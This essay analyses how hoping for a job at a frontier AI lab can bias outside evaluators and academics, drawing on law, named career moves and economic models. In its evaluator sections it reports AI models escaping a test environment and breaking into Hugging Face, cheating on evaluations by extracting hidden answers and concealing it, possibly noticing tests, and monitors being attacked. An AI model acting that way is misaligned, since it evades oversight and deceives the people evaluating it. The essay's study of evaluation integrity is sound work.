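# Future jobs at AI labs as a conflict of interest for AI evaluators and academics

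## How a possible future job can bias an evaluator

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People outside the labs test these models, check how safely the companies work, and publish research on both. Many of them have the skills that the labs hire for, and some would like a lab job one day. That prospect gives them a conflict of interest, meaning a private reason to please the company they are judging, whether or not they ever act on it. They may soften a finding, making it milder than the evidence warrants through its wording, an omission, the choice of tests or a delay. The problem concerns judgements people make before they join a lab, not what they say or stop saying once they work there.

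### The people who judge the labs

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the lab that test its models or check its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, is probably the best known. It measures what AI agents can do, investigates incidents and publishes assessments for the public, governments and companies. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, and SecureBio tests them for abilities relevant to biological weapons.

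For most of this work, the lab gives the evaluator remote access to a model before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with access close to that of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. Starting in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The chief executives of both labs have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

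Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on shared ways to measure advanced AI and produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

Academics build benchmarks, test models for flaws and propose rules. Researchers at Stanford, Cambridge, Oxford and MIT and staff of METR and Apollo wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of audits for the labs. They say users, policymakers, investors and insurers need the findings, because much of the evidence about a lab is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Legislators have begun to rely on evaluators too. Illinois will require large developers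 to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). If an auditor softens a finding, few of the people who act on it could tell.

### What counts as an interest in law

The revolving door is the movement of people between bodies that oversee an industry and the firms in it. It can be useful because someone who has built AI systems knows where to look for problems. People fear it leads to regulatory capture, in which oversight comes to serve the industry rather than the public. Capture can also happen without anyone changing jobs, for instance through lobbying. Prospective employment is a job that someone hopes for, is negotiating, or has accepted but not begun.

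Section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), covers both jobs under negotiation and jobs already accepted. It makes it a crime for a federal official to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter, such as a contract, an application or an investigation, in which the official knows that he or she, or a spouse or minor child, has a financial interest. The same applies if the official knows that the interest belongs to any organisation with which he or she "is negotiating or has any arrangement concerning prospective employment". A CAISI employee who was negotiating for a job at OpenAI would have to stay out of a contract decision in which OpenAI had money at stake, unless granted a waiver.

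The statute applies to federal officials and a few others, such as directors of Federal Reserve banks. It does not cover METR's staff, university professors or anyone at the UK institute. Even for the people it covers, it applies only if they have had contact with the employer, so it does not cover a job that someone merely hopes for.

The detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations include examples showing that an employee can want a future job without counting as "seeking employment." In one, a state health official invites a federal employee to get in touch if the employee ever wants to leave government. The employee answers that they are happy where they are, but will remember the offer. Under the rules, this employee is not seeking employment. An employee who answers that they cannot discuss a job during the current project, but would like to when it ends, is seeking employment.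 The two employees might want the job equally. An official who posts a profile on a networking site, or visits a firm to hear what the work is like, is not seeking employment either.

Drawing the line at contact with a possible employer makes sense because an investigator can find emails but can't observe whether an evaluator wants a job there. But wanting the job is what might bias the evaluator's judgement, and an evaluator can want it for years before sending the first email.

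### Five other conflicts

Discussions of evaluators' independence often run the future job together with other problems.

Past employment at a lab is also a conflict of interest, because a former employee may feel loyal to the firm or hold a grudge against it. But readers can see that job on the person's CV and allow for it, whereas a job the person hopes to get isn't listed anywhere.

Equity can also create a conflict of interest, but a rule about it is fairly easy to write because shares have an owner and usually a price. Kalkar and colleagues endorse recusal, or stepping aside, for anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation or whose immediate family does. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) likewise commits the company to recusing individuals with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating.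 The published wording does not make clear whether the hope of a job would count as a financial interest.

Evaluators differ widely in whether they accept payment from labs. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate, which never depends on the result. SecureBio takes money for some assessments and discloses which. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access. Payment puts pressure on the organisation, but a future job tempts individual employees, so METR could refuse all lab money and still employ someone who hopes to work at Anthropic.

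Dependence on the lab for access to unreleased models is also mostly a problem for organisations. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR wrote that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that the public should not rely on the exercise as formal oversight. Some groups depend less on the labs. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that if the labs cut off official relations, it would be "a bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

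Friendship and shared beliefs may be the hardest sources of bias to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab employees, who often belong to the same networks and hold similar views about the dangers of AI. These ties would influence even an evaluator who had no wish to change jobs.

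One person can have all of these conflicts at once, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator writes a lenient report and joins the lab a year later. Hope of the job might explain the report, but so might friendships at the lab or a sincere belief that the lab has the right approach, which would also explain why the evaluator wanted to work there. A ban on taking the job would remove only the first motive.

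### The four links

The hope of a lab job can lead an evaluator to soften a finding only if four conditions are met. The evaluator must think such a job is possible, believe that the findings affect the chance of getting it, have discretion over the findings, and not be held back by anything else, such as reputation, colleagues or conscience. If any condition fails, the hope of a job can't bias the findings in this way, although the other conflicts of interest remain.

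Many evaluators could plausibly expect a future job at a lab. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified people as small and heavily overlapping with lab staff, and some evaluators have moved to labs. The thought that an offer might come can bias an evaluator even if no lab has made one. But some evaluators would refuse such a job on principle, so this source of bias doesn't apply to them.

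A less obvious condition for leniency is that the evaluator believes critical findings would hurt their chances of being hired. This belief can change behaviour even if it is false. By contrast, an evaluator who thinks that labs hire whoever finds the worst flaws has a reason to look harder and report more. A lab also cannot hold a critical paragraph against its writer if it cannot tell who wrote it. Embedding evaluators in a lab probably strengthens both this belief and the expectation of a possible job, because they work for weeks among people who might later have a say in hiring.

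There is some evidence that evaluators do publish things that labs would rather not read. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research and development. This counts in METR's favour, though one harsh review cannot show how evaluators reached other judgements or what each author hoped for.

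Evaluators like to cite reputation as a restraint. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations to protect are harder to capture. Forum AI chooses such experts for its own evaluations, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is fair. However, reputation restrains evaluators only if somebody can detect that they have softened their findings, and outsiders often cannot see the evidence. Colleagues can see it, but they may also hope for jobs at the labs. Conscience can restrain only the bias that a person notices. Kalkar and colleagues point to research on expert judgement suggesting that bias can shape what experts notice, pursue and report without conscious intent. They call for research on when and how AI evaluators are swayed.

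### Where the discretion lies

An invented example shows how much discretion an evaluator has. Ruth works for a third-party evaluation organization and has three weeks to find out whether a lab's new model can break into company networks without human help. She would like to work at that lab in a year or two, though nobody there has ever mentioned a job to her.

She begins by choosing forty tasks. They can be short break-ins, many of which the model will manage, or long ones that resemble real attacks, most of which it will fail. She picks the long ones, and she has a decent argument for it. Real evaluators face similar choices. METR (2026) described trade-offs between realism, diversity and cost in building a benchmark, and acknowledged possible selection bias in its tasks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists experimental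 design, metrics and datasets among the choices that readers need to weigh against an evaluation's aims.

Next Ruth decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. With better tools and twenty attempts at each task, the model would solve fourteen of the forty, but with five attempts it solves eleven. Like other evaluators, she is short of time, and UK AISI has published a discussion of what evaluators should prioritise, including in drawing out a model's abilities, when money, people and time are limited. She stops at five attempts, so nobody learns that the model could have solved three more tasks.

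Then Ruth has to score the results. In two of the eleven successes, the model used a password that the test's designers had left accessible by mistake. She counts these as failures, which leaves nine successes.

Scoring can matter far more than that. In its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, by METR's definition, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what to do with those attempts:

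| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. Its standard rule gave the lowest figure, so a low figure is not by itself evidence that an evaluator softened its findings. Bias would be a concern if an evaluator chose the rule after seeing the results or published only one of the three figures.

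Ruth also asks the lab for records of how its monitoring would catch such an attack, and the lab declines. She can mark the safeguards as unproven or give her best guess that they work, and she chooses to guess. According to Shlegeris, a best guess rewards a lab for hiding bad news, but a harsh score for silence may be wrong and easy to discredit. When the project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some Google DeepMind staff said they found the ratings less credible.

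A possible future job can also bias how an evaluator words a result. An evaluator could truthfully describe the same result as "the model solved only nine of forty tasks" or "the model broke into nine networks without help". METR (2025) described a similar choice about its experiment on software developers, who worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Its staff considered a chart title based on "Developers Overestimate Speedup", for which they had stronger evidence, but chose one based on "AI Slows Down Developers" because they thought the measured slowdown deserved clear communication.

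Reasonable people can interpret the same evidence differently even when all the facts are published, so an evaluator with a private motive could pass off a biased reading as an honest one. METR called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. The Transformer article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* questioned whether this was reassuring. It cited Apollo's finding that the model said far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, which might mean that it noticed tests less often or only that it mentioned them less often. Nothing suggests that anyone's job hopes influenced METR's wording.

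Ruth sends her draft to the lab to check for confidential material, then spends another ten days polishing it while the lab releases the model. She has cut the number of possible successes from fourteen to nine, changed her description of the safeguards from unproven to probably adequate, and delivered the report too late to affect the release. She could defend each step to a colleague. An evaluator with no interest in the lab might have taken any of them, but it would be odd for all of them to favor the lab by chance.

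Some of this discretion is easy to remove. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing starts and to justify any later change. Such a plan would have set Ruth's tasks, number of attempts and scoring rule in advance, but it would have limited her choice of adjectives much less. Staff at a government institute can also choose how much to publish and how much to tell only the lab or ministers. A professor can decide not to study a particular lab at all, which leaves no report for anyone to check.

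## Who moves from AI evaluation and universities to the labs

A lab job can tempt an evaluator only if it is a realistic prospect. Several prominent people have moved from public bodies to frontier labs, and the labs employ their own staff to do much the same work as outside evaluators. But nobody seems to have published figures on how many evaluators or academics go on to work for frontier labs, or how soon after judging a lab they join it. The available evidence consists of rough estimates of how many people have the skills, a little information about pay, and a handful of named cases.

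### What a count would need

A useful count would start with everyone who worked at METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes on a given date and follow them for several years, including those who stayed and those who left for universities, nonprofits or ordinary software companies. A list of known moves isn't enough, because it leaves out how many people could have moved. Ten departures to labs would be 25% of a group of forty but 2.5% of a group of four hundred.

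The count would also have to record what each person worked on, because a move to Anthropic raises a possible conflict of interest for an engineer who tested Claude for AISI but not for one who maintained AISI's laptops.

Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law enacted in September 2026, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. If the register is public and names individuals, researchers could use it to follow auditors' careers and see who moves to the labs. It would probably not cover most academics and government testers.

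There also doesn't seem to be a figure for how many professors or doctoral students publish research on a lab's models or safety practices and later work for that lab. The number of doctoral graduates who enter "industry" wouldn't be a substitute, since industry includes banks, chipmakers and thousands of other firms that AI academics don't evaluate.

### How small the field is

Kalkar and colleagues claim that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with lab staff. They cite Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), *Going pro?*, which supports the claim less well than the citation suggests. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who knew about AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether AI systems deserve trust, or about related work such as model evaluation, standards and training. They asked what assurance is for, what part a third-party industry could play and what it needs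 to work well. Such interviews are a good way to learn what skills the work takes, but 15 of them can't show how many other people have those skills or where they used to work.

The interviews help explain why the field could be small. Several interviewees thought frontier systems raise new kinds of risk, such as deception or help with biological weapons, which may take different expertise to evaluate. One said the methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who audits hiring software for bias can't simply switch to testing whether a new model can break into a company's network.

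*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 UK government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, 84 of them specialists, and more than 12,500 people working in the industry. These totals are easy to misread because the study covered assurance of every kind, and most of these people have probably never tested an unreleased frontier model. The paper also cites a 2022 survey of algorithmic auditing in which only 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

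*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimated that roughly one in a thousand of three million consultants, or a few thousand people, can do machine learning research. It concluded that their firms could add to the supply of technical assurance.

Drawing on consultants might reduce the conflict of interest somewhat, because a consultant who expects to become a partner at their firm has less reason to think about a job at a lab. But the research skills that qualify a consultant to evaluate a frontier model would also help qualify them for a job at the lab, and labs can be valuable clients. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026 to create an evaluation practice. Accenture's staff might care more about keeping Anthropic as a client than about getting a job there.

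The field may also grow, which would give evaluators more alternatives to working at a lab. The UK government expects its domestic assurance market to exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, and several American states have passed laws on independent evaluation. For now, though, the demand for technical skill makes independence harder to maintain. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. An organisation that hires for that expertise will end up with people the labs would also like to hire.

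### What a lab can offer

Groves and colleagues note that AI labs' safety teams carry out their own audits and evaluations, so an evaluator could move from an outside organisation to a lab and do similar work.

Money is the obvious attraction, but there doesn't appear to be any published comparison for 2025 or 2026 of what labs, third-party evaluators, government institutes and universities pay for the same work. Labs very probably pay more than universities and government departments. The size of the gap matters because few people would risk their reputation for a 10% raise, but more might for a fivefold one.

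Even advertised salaries would be hard to compare, because a lab may offer shares whose value nobody knows yet and a university may offer tenure. AISI's *Careers* page splits pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which staff can spend however they like. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. For an engineer with a base salary of £50,000 and an allowance of £50,000, the pension contribution would be £14,485, half what someone would guess by applying the percentage to the full £100,000. The allowance presumably exists because ordinary civil service pay wouldn't attract enough technical staff.

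Some researchers would want a lab job even at the same salary. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he then believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, which had deeper access to frontier models and could work at larger scale. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He still accepts that some research goes most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full access to a leading model's internals.

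AISI tells recruits they will get access to several labs' models before release, influence over how governments handle AI, and freedom from "product pressure". A researcher at a lab wouldn't normally get to examine competitors' unreleased models.

Moral motives could draw people to the labs or keep them away. Many assurance practitioners feel strongly motivated to do good through their work, according to Groves and colleagues. That could lead some to turn down a lab job. Others might decide that a lab's safety team is the best place to prevent a disaster, and so come to view the lab more favorably.

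The size of evaluation organisations could also lead some evaluators to move to the labs. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many of these organisations as relatively small, though its main concern is their financial dependence on the companies they assess. A small organisation has few senior posts, so a good evaluator who wants to lead a large team may have to leave, and the labs are among the places with large teams.

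### Moves into and out of government institutes

Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic is the closest thing to a clear case of the revolving door in AI testing. She was the first director of the institute, now called CAISI, and left in February 2025 after a year in the post. When she left, Insurance Journal (2025) noted that she had overseen agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release. She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's short biography *Elizabeth Kelly*.

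Kelly went from heading a government testing body to working for Anthropic, one of the first companies that had agreed to let it test their models. The move is relevant, but it isn't much evidence of bias. An agreement to test a model is not a finding about the model, and Kelly's institute reached one with Anthropic's main rival too. She also left just after a change of president, when the institute's direction was uncertain, which would have been reason enough to look for another job. Judging whether the prospect of working at Anthropic affected anything she did in office would require knowing when she first considered it, which her job history doesn't show.

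People have also moved in the other direction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, as a senior adviser. A former lab employee may find it easier than most people to return to a lab, so leaving one doesn't rule out a future lab job.

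Irving's case shows that going back to a lab isn't inevitable. After about two years at AISI, he announced that he was leaving for family reasons and returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. As a former chief scientist of a government institute, he could presumably have found work at one of them. He chose instead to start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to keep advising AISI. His account suggests that his time at the institute raised his opinion of independent research. He joined thinking of the job mainly as policy advice and left arguing that organisations outside the labs might find safety strategies that the labs overlook.

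That is one person's account, written partly to recruit others to AISI. Still, any estimate of how strongly the labs attract people would have to count people like Irving as well as people like Kelly.

### Academics

The most prominent recent recruit with university ties is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who has also taught law at Stanford. He joined Anthropic as global affairs chief in August 2026, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). His hiring shows that labs recruit senior people from law and public policy. It is weak evidence about the academics who build benchmarks and test models, because a lab's reasons for hiring a former judge are unlikely to apply to them.

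Doctoral students may be more exposed to the conflict than anyone else in a university. They do much of the hands-on research, and they know roughly when they will need a job. A student who publishes a harsh paper about a lab might be applying to that lab eighteen months later, while a tenured professor who publishes the same paper can stay in the same post. The paper might hurt the student's chances, or it might be the reason the lab wants to interview them, and it's hard to say which effect is larger without data on who gets hired.

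### The Matt Clifford case

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused more trouble in Britain in 2026 than any other such move. Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research in fields from neurotechnology to climate science. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He didn't evaluate AI models, but as chair he helped to oversee research funding, and the worry was that ARIA's decisions or confidential information might benefit Anthropic.

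According to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August the department's interim permanent secretary agreed safeguards with them. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information he had obtained through ARIA to the company's advantage.

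Clifford's job became public on 2 September. He was to be managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that Clifford had planned to keep the ARIA chair while doing the job.

That plan lasted less than a week. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford keep the chair, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage.

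On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, saying that he didn't want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan noted that the Guardian instead reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah still wasn't satisfied, and Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted her as saying that "questions remain".

McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November, under stricter conditions, so that ARIA could manage the transition. During that time, ARIA could not enter partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards. Clifford also had to step aside from decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. McDonald said he was confident in these measures, but asked officials to look at how the department could better handle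 conflicts of interest.

For 33 days, from 31 July to 2 September, officials knew that Clifford, the chair of the public research funder ARIA, intended to join Anthropic, and the public did not. The safeguards covered some of that period, but they couldn't cover anything before 31 July because officials didn't yet know about his plan. Clifford had presumably been considering the job for some time by then, and McDonald's letter doesn't give the date when he and Anthropic began to talk. Neither parliamentary letter contains any evidence that ARIA favoured Anthropic. But an evaluator in the same position could have written a report in the weeks or months before anyone overseeing the work knew about the job.

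### Are evaluators too close to the labs?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators are too entwined with the labs to be called independent. He says he objects to the structure of the field, not to any individual. Labs decide whether evaluators get access to models, when they get it and what they must keep confidential. Staff at the evaluators and the labs have often worked together before.

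Alfour's examples come from most of the well-known evaluators. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and another of its leaders also came from OpenAI. A couple of people at Apollo had worked at OpenAI, and he knows of one employee who left Apollo for Google DeepMind. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. Christiano, at the US institute, once shared a house with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

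Alfour has his own interest in this debate. He thinks money spent on evaluations would do more good in campaigns for regulation, and he suggests ControlAI as one recipient. Most of his examples concern people who had already worked at a lab, which is a different conflict from the prospect of a future job there. The Apollo employee who went to Google DeepMind is the only person on the list who moved from an evaluator to a frontier lab.

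Several people disagreed with him online. One compared evaluators to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Treasury, which also exchange staff with the industry they oversee. Financial regulators need people who understand finance, and there aren't many of them, so the critic argued that competent regulators have to accept some of this movement. The critic thought it fairer to object to evaluators' particular decisions, or to their fear of losing access, than to infer bad behaviour from personal connections. Another commenter objected to the point about the shared house, which dated from nine years earlier, and took its use as a sign that there probably wasn't any stronger evidence.

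Alfour replied that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive to count. He argued that people who choose to live and work together are more likely to think alike, and that organisations can hide their decisions or present them favourably, so outsiders need to look at facts that are harder to fake. He pointed to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, an early funder of Apollo, and has since moved to Anthropic. Alfour said anyone who had paid attention to such ties could have predicted the move.

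I think both sides have part of this right, and a bit of arithmetic shows why.

 

A tie to a lab is evidence of bias only if biased evaluators have such ties more often than unbiased ones. As a made-up example, suppose that one evaluator in five is biased, and that 80% of the biased evaluators and 70% of the others have ties to a lab. Learning that an evaluator has a tie raises the probability of bias from 20% to only about 22%. In any small field where nearly everyone has some connection to the labs, knowing about a connection similarly does little to identify who is biased.

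This is a good defence of an individual evaluator but a poor one of the field, because if nearly everyone has the same ties, few people are left to notice a bias they share. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar worry in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. The worry is that such ties could produce an intellectual "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny. One participant in the argument with Alfour wanted a competent evaluation team drawn entirely from outside this social circle. That would help, but the labs would want to hire its members once they proved good at the job.

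### What the named cases can establish

The named cases show that a young evaluator can realistically hope for a lab job. People have moved from public bodies to frontier labs, sometimes into very senior jobs, and at least one evaluator has moved from Apollo to Google DeepMind.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how common such moves are, especially among the people with the most control over test results. Kelly, Clifford and Cuéllar had all held senior public positions, and Clifford and Cuéllar took jobs in international or global affairs. Newspapers cover moves to a lab by people like that, but usually not by the engineers who chose a test's tasks and scored the answers. All three went to Anthropic, which might reflect how that company hires or only which moves attracted attention.

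None of these moves shows that a finding changed. To show that, someone would need to compare the person's judgements of the future employer with their judgements of other labs, and know roughly when they began to want the job. That comparison isn't possible for Clifford, who made no findings about models. A list of moves also leaves out anyone who softened a report in the hope of an offer that never came, and it may include people whom a lab hired because they were among its toughest critics.

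## What economic theory predicts

Evaluators who want a lab job have a reason to act like the people labs hire, so the effect on their work depends on whether labs prefer lenient evaluators or demanding ones. Economists have two views of what companies look for, which *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2016) calls "quid pro quo" and "human capital". In the quid pro quo view, a company hires people who went easy on it, so the hope of a job makes evaluators' findings milder. In the human capital view, a company hires people who have shown ability, so the same hope makes evaluators work harder and miss less.

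### Leniency as the price of a job

The exchange account is the more intuitive of the two. Kempf quotes the former US congressman Barney Frank, who said that criticising a company and then hoping it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature".

*Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997) models this intuition. A regulator chooses to be either conscientious or lenient. Leniency raises the firm's profits, so the firm can afford to pay for it. Bribes are illegal and risky, so the firm instead offers the regulator a later job that pays more than their work is worth. The regulator also cares about the public and loses some self-respect by being lenient. The regulator chooses leniency if the extra income is worth more to them than that loss.

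Even in this model, taking an industry job doesn't prove that a regulator was corrupt. People learn about an industry by regulating it, so a conscientious regulator may also be worth more to that industry than to any other employer.

One problem with the exchange account is that nobody can enforce the bargain. Once the firm has its lenient decision, it could save money by not hiring the expert. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain how the bargain could hold even if nobody states it. In their model, a firm deals with a long series of experts, each of whom serves briefly. The authorities approve the firm's product unless an expert reports evidence of danger. An expert can sometimes hide such evidence but can't invent it.

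If the firm hires experts who kept quiet, later experts can see that silence was rewarded, which they couldn't see if the firm had paid a secret bribe. The firm can also defend the hire by saying that it wanted the expert's knowledge, which may be true. But the prospect of a job works as an incentive only if the firm deals with experts repeatedly and cares enough about future reports to keep rewarding past ones. In a one-off encounter, an expert would have no reason to trust the firm to reward silence later.

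### Three models in which the revolving door can help

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, modelled a single encounter between a firm and a regulator who might later work for it. The prospect of the job can improve the regulator's work in two ways. Learning about the industry makes the regulator both more employable and better at regulating. And a regulator may be tougher in order to show the firm how much he or she knows.

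Che also finds, more surprisingly, that the government may do better by tolerating some collusion. A regulator who hopes to be rewarded for staying silent must first find something to conceal, so he or she investigates harder. When some of the attempted deals fail, the government can benefit from that extra effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest inspector with no hope of a deal finds and reports 30 of a firm's 100 violations. A corrupt inspector, hoping to sell the firm silence about each violation, finds 70. If half the deals fail and those violations are reported, the public learns of 35. If nine in ten deals succeed, it learns of only seven. The case for tolerating collusion therefore depends on deals often failing, and it would be unwise to rely on that when a hidden finding might be that a model can help build a biological weapon.

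Salant (1995) studied public utilities, such as electricity companies, in *Behind the Revolving Door*. Once a utility has built a power station, it can't undo the investment, and the regulator can then hold prices too low for the company to recover its costs. Blackmon and Zeckhauser point out in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process* that consumers gain when regulators can credibly promise not to do this, because otherwise companies are reluctant to build.

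In Salant's model, managers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, and each side responds to what happened before. If their terms are limited and run concurrently, the company has very little incentive to invest, because near the end neither side has much future cooperation to lose. Staggered terms and the possibility that regulators will later work for the company can sustain cooperation for longer, so the company may invest more.

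Salant's model has a loose parallel in AI. A lab takes a risk when it opens its internal records to an evaluator, and it might open more of them to one who wants to stay on good terms. But regulators in the model do harm when they are too tough on a company, whereas the public needs evaluators to report harsh findings that are accurate. The model therefore only weakly supports letting evaluators hope for lab jobs.

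The model in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, is closer to the position of staff at METR or Apollo Research. Analysts in the model start at a credit rating agency, a private company that judges how likely borrowers are to repay, and may later move to a bank. The agency can use pay to encourage accurate work, but if an analyst leaves, the bank benefits from what the analyst has learned.

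Accuracy in this model rises when the agency monitors its analysts more closely. It also rises when banks are more profitable, because the skills that analysts build by doing good work are then worth more. Kempf, who builds on this model, notes that analysts have this incentive even if the bank can't see their records, because effort raises what they can earn at the bank even if it doesn't affect their chance of an offer.

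When credit rating analysts are more likely to leave for a bank, their ratings can become more or less accurate. The analysts have more reason to build skills that a bank would pay for, but the agency has less reason to train people it may lose. By the same logic, a little hiring by AI labs might improve METR's work, while a lot might discourage METR from training its staff.

### How wanting to look skilled can cause leniency

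Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed that the wish to look competent can make regulators more generous, whereas the skill account seems to imply that ambitious evaluators will be demanding. In her model, a regulator must make either a tough or a generous decision using imperfect information, and able regulators judge the situation correctly more often than weak ones. The firm knows which decision is correct, and it complains publicly when a tough decision is a mistake but keeps quiet when a generous one is.

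Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all regulators are able and judge correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and judge correctly 60% of the time. An employer who knows nothing else about a regulator would put the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. If regulators follow their own judgement, a tough decision that draws no complaint raises the employer's estimate to 60%, and one that draws a complaint lowers it to 20%. A generous decision leaves it at 50%, because the employer never learns whether the decision was right.

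An able regulator who thinks a tough decision is correct can expect that making it will leave the employer's estimate of the chance that they are able at 56% on average, so being tough helps. A weak regulator can expect an average of only 44%, and would look better by being generous. But if weak regulators were always generous, any tough decision would prove ability, and they would want to be tough too. They therefore end up being generous too often, but not always.

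Nobody in this model offers a job in return for leniency, and the employer the regulator wants to impress could be in another industry. A ban on joining the regulated firm therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Leaver found some support for her model in American state utility commissions. Commissioners with longer terms, who presumably worried less about their next job, were more likely to review electricity prices when costs were falling.

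Frontier labs usually know more about their models than outside evaluators do, and have much more reason to correct a report that overstates a danger than one that understates it. An evaluator who is unsure of a result may therefore choose the milder version to avoid a public correction.

### When softening pays

Whether softening a finding would pay depends on its effect on hiring, the money at stake, the risk of discovery and the evaluator's conscience. Brezis and Weiss compare the extra income with the personal cost of being lenient, but leave out the risk of discovery. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered that risk in their work on bribery. Combining the two approaches gives a simple condition. Softening pays when:

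(rise in hiring chance × total pay gain) > (chance of exposure × career loss) + personal cost of dishonesty

- **Rise in hiring chance:** how much likelier the evaluator is to get the lab job after a softened finding than after an honest one, in percentage points.
- **Total pay gain:** what the lab would pay over the whole time in the job, minus what the evaluator would have earned elsewhere.
- **Chance of exposure:** the probability that someone discovers the softening and the evaluator's reputation suffers.
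- **Career loss:** the income the evaluator would lose as a result.
- **Personal cost of dishonesty:** the sum of money that would just make up for the discomfort of having misled people.

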